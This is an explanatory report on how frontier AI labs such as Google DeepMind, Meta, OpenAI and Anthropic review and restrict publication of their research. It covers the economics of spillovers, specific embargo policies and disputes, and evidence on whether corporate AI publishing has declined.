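# Publication review and responsible disclosure at AI labs

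## Why do AI companies publish research, and why do they hold some back?

Publication review is a company's internal process for deciding whether, when and in what form its researchers may publish their findings. It matters most at frontier labs, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Much of what outsiders know about how these models work and fail comes from papers by the labs' own staff. Responsible disclosure is a related practice from computer security, in which someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the system's maker, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. Security specialists now usually call this coordinated vulnerability disclosure, and the time between the private report and publication is the disclosure window.

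Publication review and responsible disclosure can each keep a finding from the public for a while, for good reasons or bad ones. Telling the good reasons from the bad requires knowing something about how research normally reaches readers and what a company stands to gain or lose by publishing it.

### How machine-learning research circulates

A machine-learning paper usually appears first as a preprint, a manuscript that its authors post on a public server before peer review. They also submit it to one of the large annual conferences, which matter more in this field than journals do. The conference's peer reviewers, a handful of researchers from other institutions, take months to judge whether the work is sound, new and interesting enough to accept. By the time they decide, specialists have often read the preprint, tried the method and started to build on it, so the date of the preprint tends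 to settle who gets the credit.

Academic careers depend on credit for research. *Why do firms publish?* (Rotolo, Camerani and colleagues, 2022), a review of 164 studies, describes a reward system in which researchers earn standing by disclosing a result first, which favours rapid release and public scrutiny over secrecy. In the sociologist Robert Merton's classic account of the ethic behind this system, scientists treat findings as common property, judge claims by impersonal standards, set their own interests aside and doubt a result until they have checked it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, appealed to the same ideas in a public quarrel with Elon Musk in May 2024, arguing that work does not qualify as science if others cannot check and reproduce it from a published description (Houssard, 2025, *Towards Industrial Convergence*).

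In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a longstanding open problem. *Frontier models, transparency and trust* (Hammersley, 2026) notes that he announced it in a tweet instead of the usual preprint. The format matters little in this case because any mathematician can check a counterexample, but outsiders assessing a claim about how a lab's unreleased model behaves have only the lab's description to go on.

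A university researcher can usually post a preprint as soon as the co-authors agree. At a company, people who did not write the manuscript first review it on the company's behalf, and they may approve it, ask for cuts, delay it or refuse it. Outside readers see only the papers that pass this review.

### What a company gains by publishing

Rotolo and colleagues found five reasons in the literature for why companies publish research: access to outside knowledge, hiring and keeping researchers, patent strategy, reputation, and help in selling products. Knowledge and hiring came up most often, each in about a third of the studies. Those counts measure how often scholars have written about each reason, which may differ from how much it matters to managers. Most of the firm-level studies also covered only one industry, often drugs, biotechnology or chemicals.

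For AI companies, hiring is probably the strongest of the five reasons to publish. Houssard cites an estimate that 70 per cent of new AI doctorates go straight into industry, and many of these people value publishing for its own sake. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote to Musk that the company could rightly stop sharing its science later, but that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Internal Tech Emails, an online archive, reproduces the whole message. OpenAI (2024) quoted the sentence in a public reply to Musk's lawsuit, but ended the quotation just before the words about recruitment.

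Companies also publish research to build their reputations. Referees who accept a paper vouch for its quality, and investors, customers and governments who cannot judge the research themselves can rely on that. DeepMind produced 12 per cent of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022, more than Microsoft or Stanford, according to a count by the search company Zeta Alpha reported by Sifted, a technology news site. Anthropic likewise pointed to its safety research in *Core views on AI safety*, published in March 2023. The company gave its motto as "show, don't tell" and described a steady stream of research that it believed had broad value for the AI community.

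Publishing also brings in work that the company does not pay for. Outsiders test the method, find its errors and extend it. Academics are more willing to share data and unpublished results with company researchers who publish in return, and Rotolo and colleagues report that academics may shut out those who do not. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) found that research activity among language-model specialists rose significantly after Meta openly released its model LLaMA. Meta released the model itself and not just a paper, so a paper alone should have a smaller effect.

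If a company publishes a method and enough outsiders adopt it, new recruits arrive already trained in it and outside tools fit the company's systems. Publishing an idea also makes it hard for anyone else to patent. Rotolo and colleagues give the example of the drug company Merck, which in 1994 put data on human gene sequences in the public domain so that nobody could patent the genes and block its later drug development.

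### The spillover trade-off

Publishing hurts a company when rivals benefit from its research without paying for it, an effect called spillover. In *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020) measured this for 3,807 listed American manufacturers between 1980 and 2015. They gathered about 800,000 scientific papers by the firms' employees and looked for patents that cited them. They counted citations in a firm's own patents as internal use and citations in other firms' patents as spillover, with more weight given to citations between firms that sold into the same markets.

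In a model by Arora and colleagues, a firm keeps adding research until the saving on its own product development no longer covers the price of the research plus the profit it loses because a rival can now innovate more cheaply. The data fit this model. Firms that used their own science published more of it, while firms whose rivals used it published less, and the stock market valued their research less highly. About 0.63 of a citation by the firm itself made up for the value lost to one citation by a rival. But according to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021), the two kinds of citation were equally common in 1990, and by 2015 those by rivals were twice as likely. Arora and colleagues calculate that this shift could account for up to 40 per cent of the fall in corporate publishing over the period they studied.

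They got a result in the same direction from a second estimate, which used differences in research tax credits to isolate changes in rivals' patenting, but they do not claim to have proved cause and effect. They also found that much outside use comes from firms that hardly compete with the publisher, so it does the publisher little harm. However, papers that a firm's own patents cited were almost ten times as likely to attract citations from outside, which suggests that the research a company would most like to keep to itself tends to be the research that others want.

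Research at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto, which Arora and colleagues cite, benefited both Xerox and other companies. Apple, Microsoft and 3Com turned its discoveries into products, but inventions close to Xerox's core business, such as the laser printer, repaid the company's investment, at least for a time.

The transformer is the standard example in AI of published research helping a rival. In 2017 a team at Google published this design for neural networks, in which the model processes each word by weighing the other words in the passage by their relevance to it. The design ran efficiently on chips that do many calculations at once, and it kept improving as researchers made it larger. Habibi notes that "large language model" now mostly refers to models with this architecture, and that the first generation, in 2019, included OpenAI's GPT-2 (the T stands for transformer) and Google's T5.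 When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, Google faced a competing product built on its own published idea. One DeepMind researcher later told the Financial Times, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now" (quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025).

This case shows that a spillover can be enormous, but Google may not have been able to prevent it. Researchers take what they know with them when they change employers, and other teams were working on the same problems. Google also built its own models on the transformer and used improvements that outsiders published.

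Arora and colleagues use papers as their measure of research, so in their account doing research and publishing it go together. A lab with a finished result in hand faces a narrower choice. It can use the result internally whether it publishes or not, and the money for the research is already gone. Write G for everything the company gains by publishing (recruits, reputation, outside criticism, adoption) and S for the profit it loses to spillovers. A company that cares only about profit then publishes when

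G > S

In this example with invented numbers, a lab develops a training method that cuts its computing costs. Publishing immediately would gain the lab $4 million, but rivals would use the method to take $12 million of its profit, so the lab holds the paper back. Six months later, rivals have worked out much of the method themselves. Publishing would now lose the lab only $3 million and still gain it $3.5 million, so it publishes. A fixed delay like this is called an embargo, and the example shows why a company might prefer one to refusing outright to publish.

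The same example also gives a reason to let companies withhold research. If the lab had to publish at once, the project would return 15 + 4 − 12 = $7 million on a cost of $10 million, and the lab would not fund it. Some research may therefore get done only if the company can keep it secret. However, much of the $12 million that the company would lose is a gain to its rivals and to the customers who get a better or cheaper product from them, so a delay that benefits the company may not benefit the public.

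How much a company shares also depends on how far ahead it is. Habibi found that developers were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to release a new model openly when its lead over the best open model was ten points larger on a 100-point benchmark. The same incentive applies to papers, since a company in the lead has more to give away by publishing.

The inequality also leaves out the benefit a lab gets from its rivals' research. Arora and colleagues found that a firm's market value tended to rise with the stock of papers its rivals had published. Each lab therefore does best if it withholds its own research while the others publish, but if they all do this, they all have less of each other's research to learn from.

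### Five grounds for holding a paper back

A company may stop a paper to avoid commercial loss, but also because the paper contains errors, creates legal risk, exposes personal or customer data, could be dangerous if misused, or could embarrass the company. Academic researchers would accept some of these reasons and reject others.

Delaying a paper to check for mistakes is easy to justify, because careful scientists do this anyway and the delay ends when the authors have fixed the problem. Legal risk is harder to justify as a reason for holding research back. A paper may breach a contract with a data supplier, which no academic would defend. But a paper may also create legal risk because it is right, for instance if it shows that a model reproduces copyrighted text. Merton's norms don't support withholding a true result to avoid a lawsuit.

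Researchers also accept limits that protect personal data. A study of how people use a chatbot may quote private conversations from users who never agreed to appear in it. Researchers usually remove or aggregate such data and publish the rest, so privacy seldom justifies withholding a whole paper.

Danger is the most disputed reason for withholding research. Sutskever gave an early version of the argument in a 2016 email, writing that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware build the unsafe kind. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it published most of its AI research at the time but expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns. Many academics accept some restraint of this sort, but they are likely to ask how serious the danger is, whether leaving out a few details would remove it, and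 when the restriction will end. Responsible disclosure answers the last question, since the person who finds a flaw intends from the start to publish it.

Commercial secrecy conflicts directly with academic norms, which reward disclosure. Academics who work with companies tolerate a short delay, typically so that someone can file a patent application, but an open-ended delay defeats the purpose of those norms. Worries about trade secrets also led Anthropic and OpenAI to seek control over what outside evaluators publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026).

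Nobody defends withholding research to avoid embarrassment. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, former DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times that the lab had held back work showing Google's own models performing worse than others. These accounts of internal decisions come from unnamed people, and a reviewer could have had other objections to the same papers. If the accounts are accurate, though, the lab broke the norm that scientists should set their own interests aside, and withheld results that customers choosing between models would have wanted to see.

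## How does a paper get approved inside a frontier lab?

The fullest public description of publication review at a frontier lab comes from a dispute at Google. In late 2020 the company asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models that she and her co-authors had already submitted to a conference. Staff and managers then argued in public about what the normal review steps were. No frontier lab appears to have published its full procedure, and the policies that labs have published cover only a few points. Outsiders have to piece together the rest from such disputes, from what named researchers have written, and from press reports that rely on unnamed staff.

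### Google's ordinary approval step

Gebru's paper went through several reviews before it left the company. VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020) summarises an open letter describing them from Google Walkout for Real Change, an employee group. A subject expert and Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, approved the paper in September 2020, and nearly 30 colleagues assessed it. The authors then submitted it to PubApprove, Google's formal review for outside publication. Vice's *Google's firing of an ethics researcher shows the limits* reports that they submitted it on 7 October and received approval the next day.

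In November managers told the authors to retract the paper or remove their names from it. Approval in PubApprove was therefore not final, and managers could reverse it weeks later, after the paper had gone to a conference. Jeff Dean, then Google's head of research, said teams had to allow two weeks for review and complained of short notice in an email to staff. But Google had cleared the paper in a day, so reviewers either did not enforce the two-week rule strictly or made an exception.

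The two sides also disagreed about what the review was for. Dean told staff that the paper fell short of Google's standard because it "ignored too much relevant research", Fortune (2020) reported. He meant recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. But Nicolas Le Roux, a Google scientist, said that the company had designed the review to check for sensitive material, according to Information Age's *Google sacks AI expert over research paper*. A conference's referees normally judge whether a paper takes account of the relevant literature. If Le Roux was right, Google held this paper to a test that other papers did not face at that stage. Dean maintained that the paper had gone through the regular process, Gebru called the process opaque and irregular, and outsiders had no published standard by which to decide who was right.

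DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, was still a separate lab at the time, with its own procedures. In a post about putting its principles into practice, DeepMind (2022) described years of work on internal toolkits and processes, and asked how researchers can predict benefits and harms that may lie far in the future. The description is too general for an author to tell whether a particular paper would pass.

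### The 2023 rule: products before papers

At a quarterly meeting in February 2023, Dean told Google's research staff to hold off sharing their work outside the company, according to a Washington Post report excerpted by Slashdot. ChatGPT had come out three months earlier, and Dean said OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. From then on, Google would share a paper only after turning the work into a product.

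Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* notes that the Post relied on people familiar with the meeting. The sources for the rule are therefore anonymous, although the report names the speaker and the occasion. The Post also reported that Google had introduced new metrics to get research into products faster. Fox Business asked Google for comment, but the full text of its article, carried by DP Tribune, contains no reply.

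Under the 2023 rule, authors had to wait for a product team to use their findings, as well as for people to read the paper under PubApprove. They had little control over when or whether a team would use the work. A method that makes a chatbot cheaper to run might reach a product within months, but a study of why large models fail at some kinds of reasoning might never become part of one. It is unclear from the press accounts how Google treated studies like that. Applied literally, the rule would have blocked them permanently, but that seems unlikely given how much Google's researchers went on publishing. Managers probably applied the rule to work of obvious commercial value and let much of the rest through.

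### The 2025 rule: a six-month embargo

Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, in 2023. On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the merged lab had tightened its publication rules again. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The new rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals, according to Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). *Shifting Tides*, Berkowitz's blog post about the same report, adds that the embargo applied to "strategic" papers on generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) and that authors had to convince several people of a paper's merits.

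On this account, someone at DeepMind first decides whether a generative AI paper is strategic, and strategic papers are delayed. The authors also need several people to agree to publication, and presumably any one of them can refuse. Summaries of the report differ on the length of the delay. Investing.com describes a six-month embargo, while ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* describes delays of up to six months and says that DeepMind blocked some other papers entirely. The difference matters to authors because "up to six months" may often mean two. The summaries also leave open who decides what is strategic, and whether the six months start when the draft is finished or after the last approval. In the second case, the time spent collecting approvals would add to the delay.

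DeepMind did not dispute that it had changed its policy, according to ITdaily, but said that it still shared a lot of research with academics. According to Berkowitz, who gives the fullest account of the reply, DeepMind argued that the rules help researchers avoid wasted effort by making clear early on which work they can publish, and said that it still published hundreds of papers a year. The first argument has some force, because a researcher who learns in January that a topic is off limits loses much less work than one who learns it in June with a finished manuscript. However, it only supports deciding early, and is no reason to hold a paper for half a year after DeepMind has judged it fit to publish.

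Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on AI systems, has described the tightening under his own name. He joined Google Brain in 2018 and left DeepMind in March 2025, four weeks before the Financial Times published its report. Carlini (2025) wrote in *Career Update* that getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult than when I first joined". He said he had managed to write his papers only by forcing his way through, regardless of the rules. He chose not to publish the specifics of his complaints, so his post supports the claim that review became harder but not the claim about a six-month embargo. His papers were about security, which suggests that stricter review also applied to work that would not help a rival build a better model.

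DeepMind's leader, Demis Hassabis, later confirmed the commercial motive on the record. He told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that because of commercial pressure "some of those things can't be shared quite as openly anymore". He called this a shame but understandable. He was speaking about the industry in general and did not describe any rule.

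It is unclear whether the embargo still applies. In August 2026 Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over daily operations, reporting directly to Google's chief executive. Dean, who had announced the 2023 rule, left the company. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), unnamed engineers said that Google was absorbing the lab into the rest of the company. A Google spokesperson replied that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and "research autonomy". Neither side mentioned publication. If the engineers are right, people responsible for products may gain more say over papers, though this is still a guess.

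### Meta's extra review for FAIR

Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab, FAIR, had long been among the more open corporate labs, and it created PyTorch, a free toolkit for building neural networks. The Information reported that Meta began requiring an additional review of FAIR's research before publication in the autumn of 2025. Meta had spent the year reorganising its AI work, and had pushed FAIR to contribute more to products and spend less time sharing research that could help competitors.

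All the sources for this are anonymous. Two people told The Information that the extra review existed. Six said that some members of FAIR saw it as a new restriction on their freedom to share research, and two said that LeCun had talked of stepping down as FAIR's chief scientist. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*, a short summary of the same report, cites all six as sources for the extra review, which makes the evidence for it look stronger than it was.

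A Meta spokesperson told The Information that "we have not prevented researchers from publishing", as quoted in heise online's *FAIR*. That statement is compatible with everything the unnamed staff said about the review, because an added reviewer can delay a paper by a few weeks or months without preventing its publication. In the words heise online quotes, the spokesperson did not deny that Meta had added a step.

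Much less is known about how FAIR's extra review step works than about DeepMind's rules. The reports do not identify the extra reviewers or say what they look for, and they mention no fixed delay. The available evidence fits a second reader who checks for customer data, which would be a minor burden. It also fits a product manager with a veto, who would change which papers FAIR's researchers choose to write.

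### OpenAI's unpublished policy

The best evidence about OpenAI's publication rules comes from Miles Brundage, who worked there for more than six years, first as a policy researcher and later as an adviser to its executives and board, before leaving in October 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he said that he had "helped write several iterations of OpenAI's policies" on publishing. The company does not appear to have made any version public.

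Brundage thought it reasonable for companies to set some limits on publishing, although he had not always agreed with OpenAI's approach. He said OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its output "from so many different angles", that he could no longer publish on all the topics that mattered to him. This suggests that several reviewers with different concerns check a paper at OpenAI, though he did not list them. He had helped shape the policy and spoke warmly of the company as he left, so he had little obvious reason to exaggerate.

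OpenAI has given a public reason for sharing less research, but it is too broad to be a criterion for judging papers. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share its research so widely. He argued that if AI will one day be extremely potent, "it just does not make sense to open-source", according to remarks reproduced by DP Tribune. This argument applies to almost any advance in AI, so it doesn't help a reviewer decide which papers should wait. It is even less useful for papers that would not help anyone build a model, such as those on economics. In December 2025 unnamed staff told WIRED that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish some of its economic research, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. The company replied that its economists do rigorous work that helps the public understand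 AI's effects, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

### Anthropic's line between safety and capabilities

Anthropic has published the clearest rule of the four labs. In its 2023 statement on AI safety, Anthropic sorted its research into three types:

- Capabilities research makes models better at tasks in general. It includes work that makes language models more efficient or that improves reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results.
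- Alignment capabilities research develops ways of training models to be more helpful, honest and harmless.
- Alignment science tests how well such training works and whether models are really aligned, partly by studying what happens inside them.

Anthropic wrote that it generally does not publish capabilities research, because it does not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It set no such limit on its alignment work.

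This rule lets an outsider predict how Anthropic would treat many papers. The company would publish a study of whether models deceive their users, but would keep a faster training algorithm to itself. Methods that make a model both safer and more useful are harder to classify. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it towards the kind they prefer. Anthropic counts this as alignment research, but acknowledges that people in the field dispute whether it "really" was safety research. It also says its alignment methods are often economically valuable. Someone at Anthropic has to classify each new method, and a reviewer who wanted to protect a valuable one could call it capabilities research. The word "generally" in the rule also allows exceptions.

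Carlini, who moved from DeepMind to Anthropic, described the same line between what Anthropic publishes and what it keeps private in 2025, after spending more than twenty hours talking to people there, from co-founders to junior researchers. As he understood it, Anthropic publishes safety research because everyone needs to be safe and safety should not be a competitive advantage. He thought it keeps quiet about how it trains the best models and designs products because it does not regard that work as research. This reason for secrecy is closer to ordinary commercial practice than the one in the 2023 statement, which was the danger of faster progress. Both reasons would keep most of the same papers private, so outsiders cannot easily tell from Anthropic's publications which one it applies in a given case. Carlini wrote before he had started the job, and he did not know whether others would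 get the assurances he had received.

Company staff may also read non-research writing before publication. In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith was about to join Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude. He wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he had shown the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, and that he spoke only for himself. Many employees would do the same as a courtesy, so the example does not show that Anthropic could have blocked the post.

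### What a delay costs the author

Gebru's paper, the subject of Google's 2020 dispute, entered PubApprove on 7 October, received approval on 8 October, and was meant for a conference the following March. If reviewers had taken the full two weeks, the embargo would have lasted until 21 October, and the authors would have missed any submission deadline between 8 and 21 October.

Suppose that DeepMind's later six-month embargo had applied to this paper, starting at approval, and that the conference meets every March.

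| | No embargo | Six-month embargo |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 8 October 2020 | 8 October 2020 |
| Earliest preprint | 8 October 2020 | 8 April 2021 |
| Earliest conference | March 2021 | March 2022 |

The embargo delays the preprint by six months but the conference paper by a year, because it ends just after the 2021 meeting and the authors must wait for the next one. With luckier timing, they might not miss a conference. A lab could reduce the delay by letting authors submit confidentially during the embargo, since referees take months to decide anyway. It is unclear from the published accounts whether DeepMind allows this.

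During those months another group may publish the same result. If the chance of this is p in any one month, the chance that it happens at least once in n months is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the chance that someone else publishes first is 5 per cent a month, an invented figure, it is 26 per cent over a six-month embargo. At 10 per cent a month, it is 47 per cent. The real monthly figure must vary a great deal between topics, but it is probably high in generative AI, the field the embargo reportedly covers, because many well-funded teams there work on similar problems.

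An author who loses this race can still publish, but has to cite the other group and convince referees that something in the paper is new. An internal draft with an earlier date is little help, since credit usually goes to whoever posts a preprint first. The idea may also spread during the embargo without the author's name on it. People at leading labs told Albergotti that staff change employers so fast that companies might as well publish their research. If that is right, a rival can hear about a method from a new recruit months before its inventor is allowed to claim it publicly.

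How much this matters depends on the researcher. ITdaily reports that an unnamed DeepMind scientist told the Financial Times that being unable to publish is "a career killer". That is probably too strong for someone who plans to stay at the company, where colleagues and managers know who did the work. It is more plausible for someone a year or two out of a doctorate who may later want a university post and will need papers to get it. Junior staff are also less able to push a paper through, as Carlini did, so review may favour authors with enough standing to insist, whatever the merits of their papers.

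### What outsiders cannot see

Labs announce the papers they publish but keep no public count of those they refuse, so DeepMind's figure of hundreds of papers a year is hard to interpret. If a lab published 300 papers, readers could not tell whether it had refused another 20, about 6 per cent of the total, or another 300, which would be half.

Even an accurate rejection rate could mislead, because researchers tend to avoid topics they know will not pass, and the papers they would have written are never counted. A lab with very strict rules that everyone understands could therefore honestly report that it rejects almost nothing. DeepMind presents this avoidance as a benefit when it defends its rules by saying that they tell people early what they can publish.

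The reasons for refusals are also mostly private. In the Google case, VentureBeat reported, Dean said the authors had received feedback on why the paper fell short, while the employees' letter said leadership had given none in writing. Both statements may be true if a manager explained the decision aloud. But when nobody writes a reason down, even people inside the company will find it difficult to check later, and the company can easily substitute a better one.

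It is also unclear what authors can do if they disagree with a refusal. The closest thing to a published route is OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which took its present form in January. It lets staff report misconduct or AI safety concerns to the company's compliance team, anonymously if they wish. A researcher who believed that OpenAI had refused a paper to hide a dangerous flaw could use it. The compliance team would then check whether the right people had made the decision with enough information, and could refer the matter to senior leaders or a board committee. OpenAI states that this check is not a formal investigation.

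The policy's examples of misconduct and safety concerns do not include refusing to publish a paper, so an economist whose finding was merely unwelcome would struggle to file a complaint under either category. The policy also advises staff who disagree with a decision to ask whether the company made it with good intent, sound reasoning and real debate. If it did, according to the policy, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". An author who never learned why a paper was refused would have no way to judge whether the decision met that standard.

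## Are the labs publishing less than they used to?

Google DeepMind probably released fewer papers on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023, but companies as a whole posted more AI preprints in 2025 than in any of the previous four years. The available counts cover different companies and different kinds of paper. Most end before April 2025, when DeepMind's embargo became public, and none appears to cover 2026.

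### Counts for individual labs

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five companies with six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, mostly by searching OpenAlex, an open database of research, for terms such as "language model" and "transformer". OpenAlex has no papers from Anthropic and only some from OpenAI, so they added papers and research posts from those companies' websites. They split the credit for each paper among its authors' employers, so a paper with two of its four authors at OpenAI counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

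| Company | Papers, adjusted for authorship | Average citations per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 32 |
| Meta | 64 | 196 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 278 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 131 |

The DeepMind row includes the rest of Google. Meta's total is probably too low, because the researchers did not collect papers from its website. Carnegie Mellon had the highest total among the universities, at 878.

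Strauss and colleagues also charted papers per year up to 2024. They saw "some evidence of a broad-based decline" between 2023 and 2024. Excluding Meta, DeepMind's output fell furthest, both in number of papers and proportionally, though they do not give a percentage for the fall. Output from Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also declined noticeably.

The university declines are a reason to distrust part of this result. Vetoes by product managers can't explain a decline at Berkeley, and the field was growing fast. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, counted 21,847 preprints in the AI category of arXiv, the main preprint server, in 2023 and 33,061 in 2024. It is hard to believe that three leading universities wrote fewer papers on language models in the same year. More likely, OpenAlex had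 not yet added all the recent papers or had not matched them all to the right institutions. Gaps like these would lower the companies' counts too, so only the part of DeepMind's fall that exceeds the universities' fall is evidence of a change at DeepMind.

Strauss and colleagues also found that corporate work on alignment and model testing accelerated, while attention to bias declined. Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers dealt with areas where a deployed model can do serious harm, such as medicine, finance, misinformation or persuasion. Universities also neglected these areas, which made up 6 per cent of their papers.

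### Industry's share of conference papers

Studies of conferences go back further but treat industry as a single group. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) examined all 56,800 main-track papers at five leading AI conferences from 2014 to 2024. It used a language model to identify papers with at least one author working in industry, and the model was right about 96 per cent of the time in a hand check of 160 papers. The share of papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then declined notably.

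Coakley and colleagues describe this as a decline in the number of industry papers, but their chart shows percentages of all papers. The five conferences published 6,616 papers in 2021 and 12,026 in 2024, so the number of industry papers fell only if industry's share dropped by more than 45 per cent. If companies contributed to 30 per cent of papers in 2021, for instance, their share would have to be below 16.5 per cent in 2024. A smaller drop would mean that companies published more papers while universities increased their output faster.

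*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) measured industry's role by checking which of 49,811 papers, from ten conferences between 1998 and 2022, listed a company among the funders in their acknowledgements. Industry funded 4 per cent of papers in 2016, 11 per cent in 2020 and 9 per cent in 2022. Lab employees seldom thank their employer for a grant, so this method probably misses more of the labs' own papers than of the university work that companies fund. It also leaves out NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, which was missing from the database.

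The timing of this fall matters more than its size. Gnewuch and Ruas's data end in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, before Google told its researchers to put products ahead of papers. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a separate count of conference papers, also found that industry involvement surged around 2020 and had subsided by 2022 and 2023. Its list of leading companies has 612 papers from Microsoft Research Asia and only 57 from Google, so it is a poor guide to the frontier labs. But if industry's share did begin to fall in 2021 or 2022, the publication rules that the press reported later cannot have started the decline.

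### Why the remaining papers might look better

Coakley and colleagues also checked whether each experimental paper included seven things that help others repeat the work: pseudocode, code, public data, the split between training and test data, and details of the hardware, software versions and experimental settings. Academic papers usually did better on these in the early years. From 2018 industry papers more often did better, and they stayed ahead as industry's share of papers fell.

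Selection could explain why companies would publish a smaller share of their papers and also be more open in those they publish. Suppose that a company's researchers write 100 papers a year. Fifty are academic in style, and 80 per cent of those are well documented. The other fifty are close to a product, and only 20 per cent of those are well documented, because researchers have to leave out details. Half of the company's papers are then well documented. If reviewers start to block 40 of the product-related papers, 60 papers remain, of which 42, or 70 per cent, are well documented, even though none of the researchers has become more open.

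Coakley and colleagues similarly suggest that the remaining industry papers may be essentially academic research, with code that no longer gives the company an edge. However, industry papers started to improve in 2018, when industry's share was at or near its peak, so a later withdrawal of commercial papers cannot explain why the improvement began. Companies may simply have become more open along with the rest of the field. Across all authors, the proportion of papers with both public code and public data rose from 11 per cent in 2014 to 64 per cent in 2024.

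Industry's lead is also modest. Over the whole period, industry papers had the higher rate in 200 comparisons and academic papers in 177, a difference that could be due to chance. In 2024, academic papers still shared code more often at all five conferences, while industry papers more often described how they had divided their data. This is roughly what we would expect if companies follow academic standards except where doing so might help a competitor.

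### Preprints up to 2025

Preprints show changes sooner than conference papers do. Maganur and Kejriwal collected papers in arXiv's AI category from 2021 to 2025 and used a language model to sort them by the authors' institutions.

| Year | All papers | Industry authors only | Industry-only share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12,520 | 729 | 5.8% |
| 2022 | 14,805 | 822 | 5.6% |
| 2023 | 21,847 | 1,219 | 5.6% |
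| 2024 | 33,061 | 1,902 | 5.8% |
| 2025 | 44,832 | 2,594 | 5.8% |

Companies posted more than three times as many papers of their own in 2025 as in 2021, growing about as fast as the field. Papers that company and university researchers wrote together grew more slowly, and their share of the total fell from 20 per cent in 2021 to 17 per cent in 2025. But the model could not classify over a third of the 2025 papers. Maganur and Kejriwal checked 50 of these by hand and found that 30 per cent were joint work. Adding that proportion of the unclassified papers raises the joint share for 2025 to about 28 per cent, slightly above the 2024 figure calculated the same way. Both the apparent fall and the corrected rise are uncertain because the sample was small.

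This is the strongest evidence against a general decline in publishing. It does not rule out a decline at the frontier labs, because "industry" here includes every start-up, bank and chipmaker that posts a preprint. If one lab had cut its output from 200 papers a year to 100, the 2025 industry total would have been less than 4 per cent lower.

### What the labs disclose about their models

A lab can also publish as many papers as before but put less in them. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models, including how they built them and how people use them. In the 2025 edition, Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and the score of Mistral, a French developer, fell from 55 to 18. Of the six companies that have appeared in every edition, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second-to-last in 2025. Meta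 issued no technical report for its flagship model Llama 4, and Google released its report for Gemini 2.5 late. The index changed some of its questions in 2025, which may explain part of the drop in scores but not the change in ranking, since the companies all faced the same questions.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar change among the largest systems. The developers of several, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, no longer disclose the training code, the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the size of the dataset or how long training took. Rivals would want these details most, so commercial secrecy is an obvious explanation. But the executives who decide what goes into a model's technical report may have little to do with reviewing researchers' papers, and a company could disclose less about its models without reviewing papers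 more strictly.

### Does a fall in papers mean stricter review?

The number of papers that a lab publishes in a year depends on four things:

papers = R × d × a × c

Here R is the number of researchers, d is the number of drafts each finishes, a is the share of drafts that pass review, and c is the share of approved work that appears as a paper rather than in another form. Small declines in several of these can together cause a large drop in the count. If each fell by 12 per cent, for example, the count would fall by 40 per cent.

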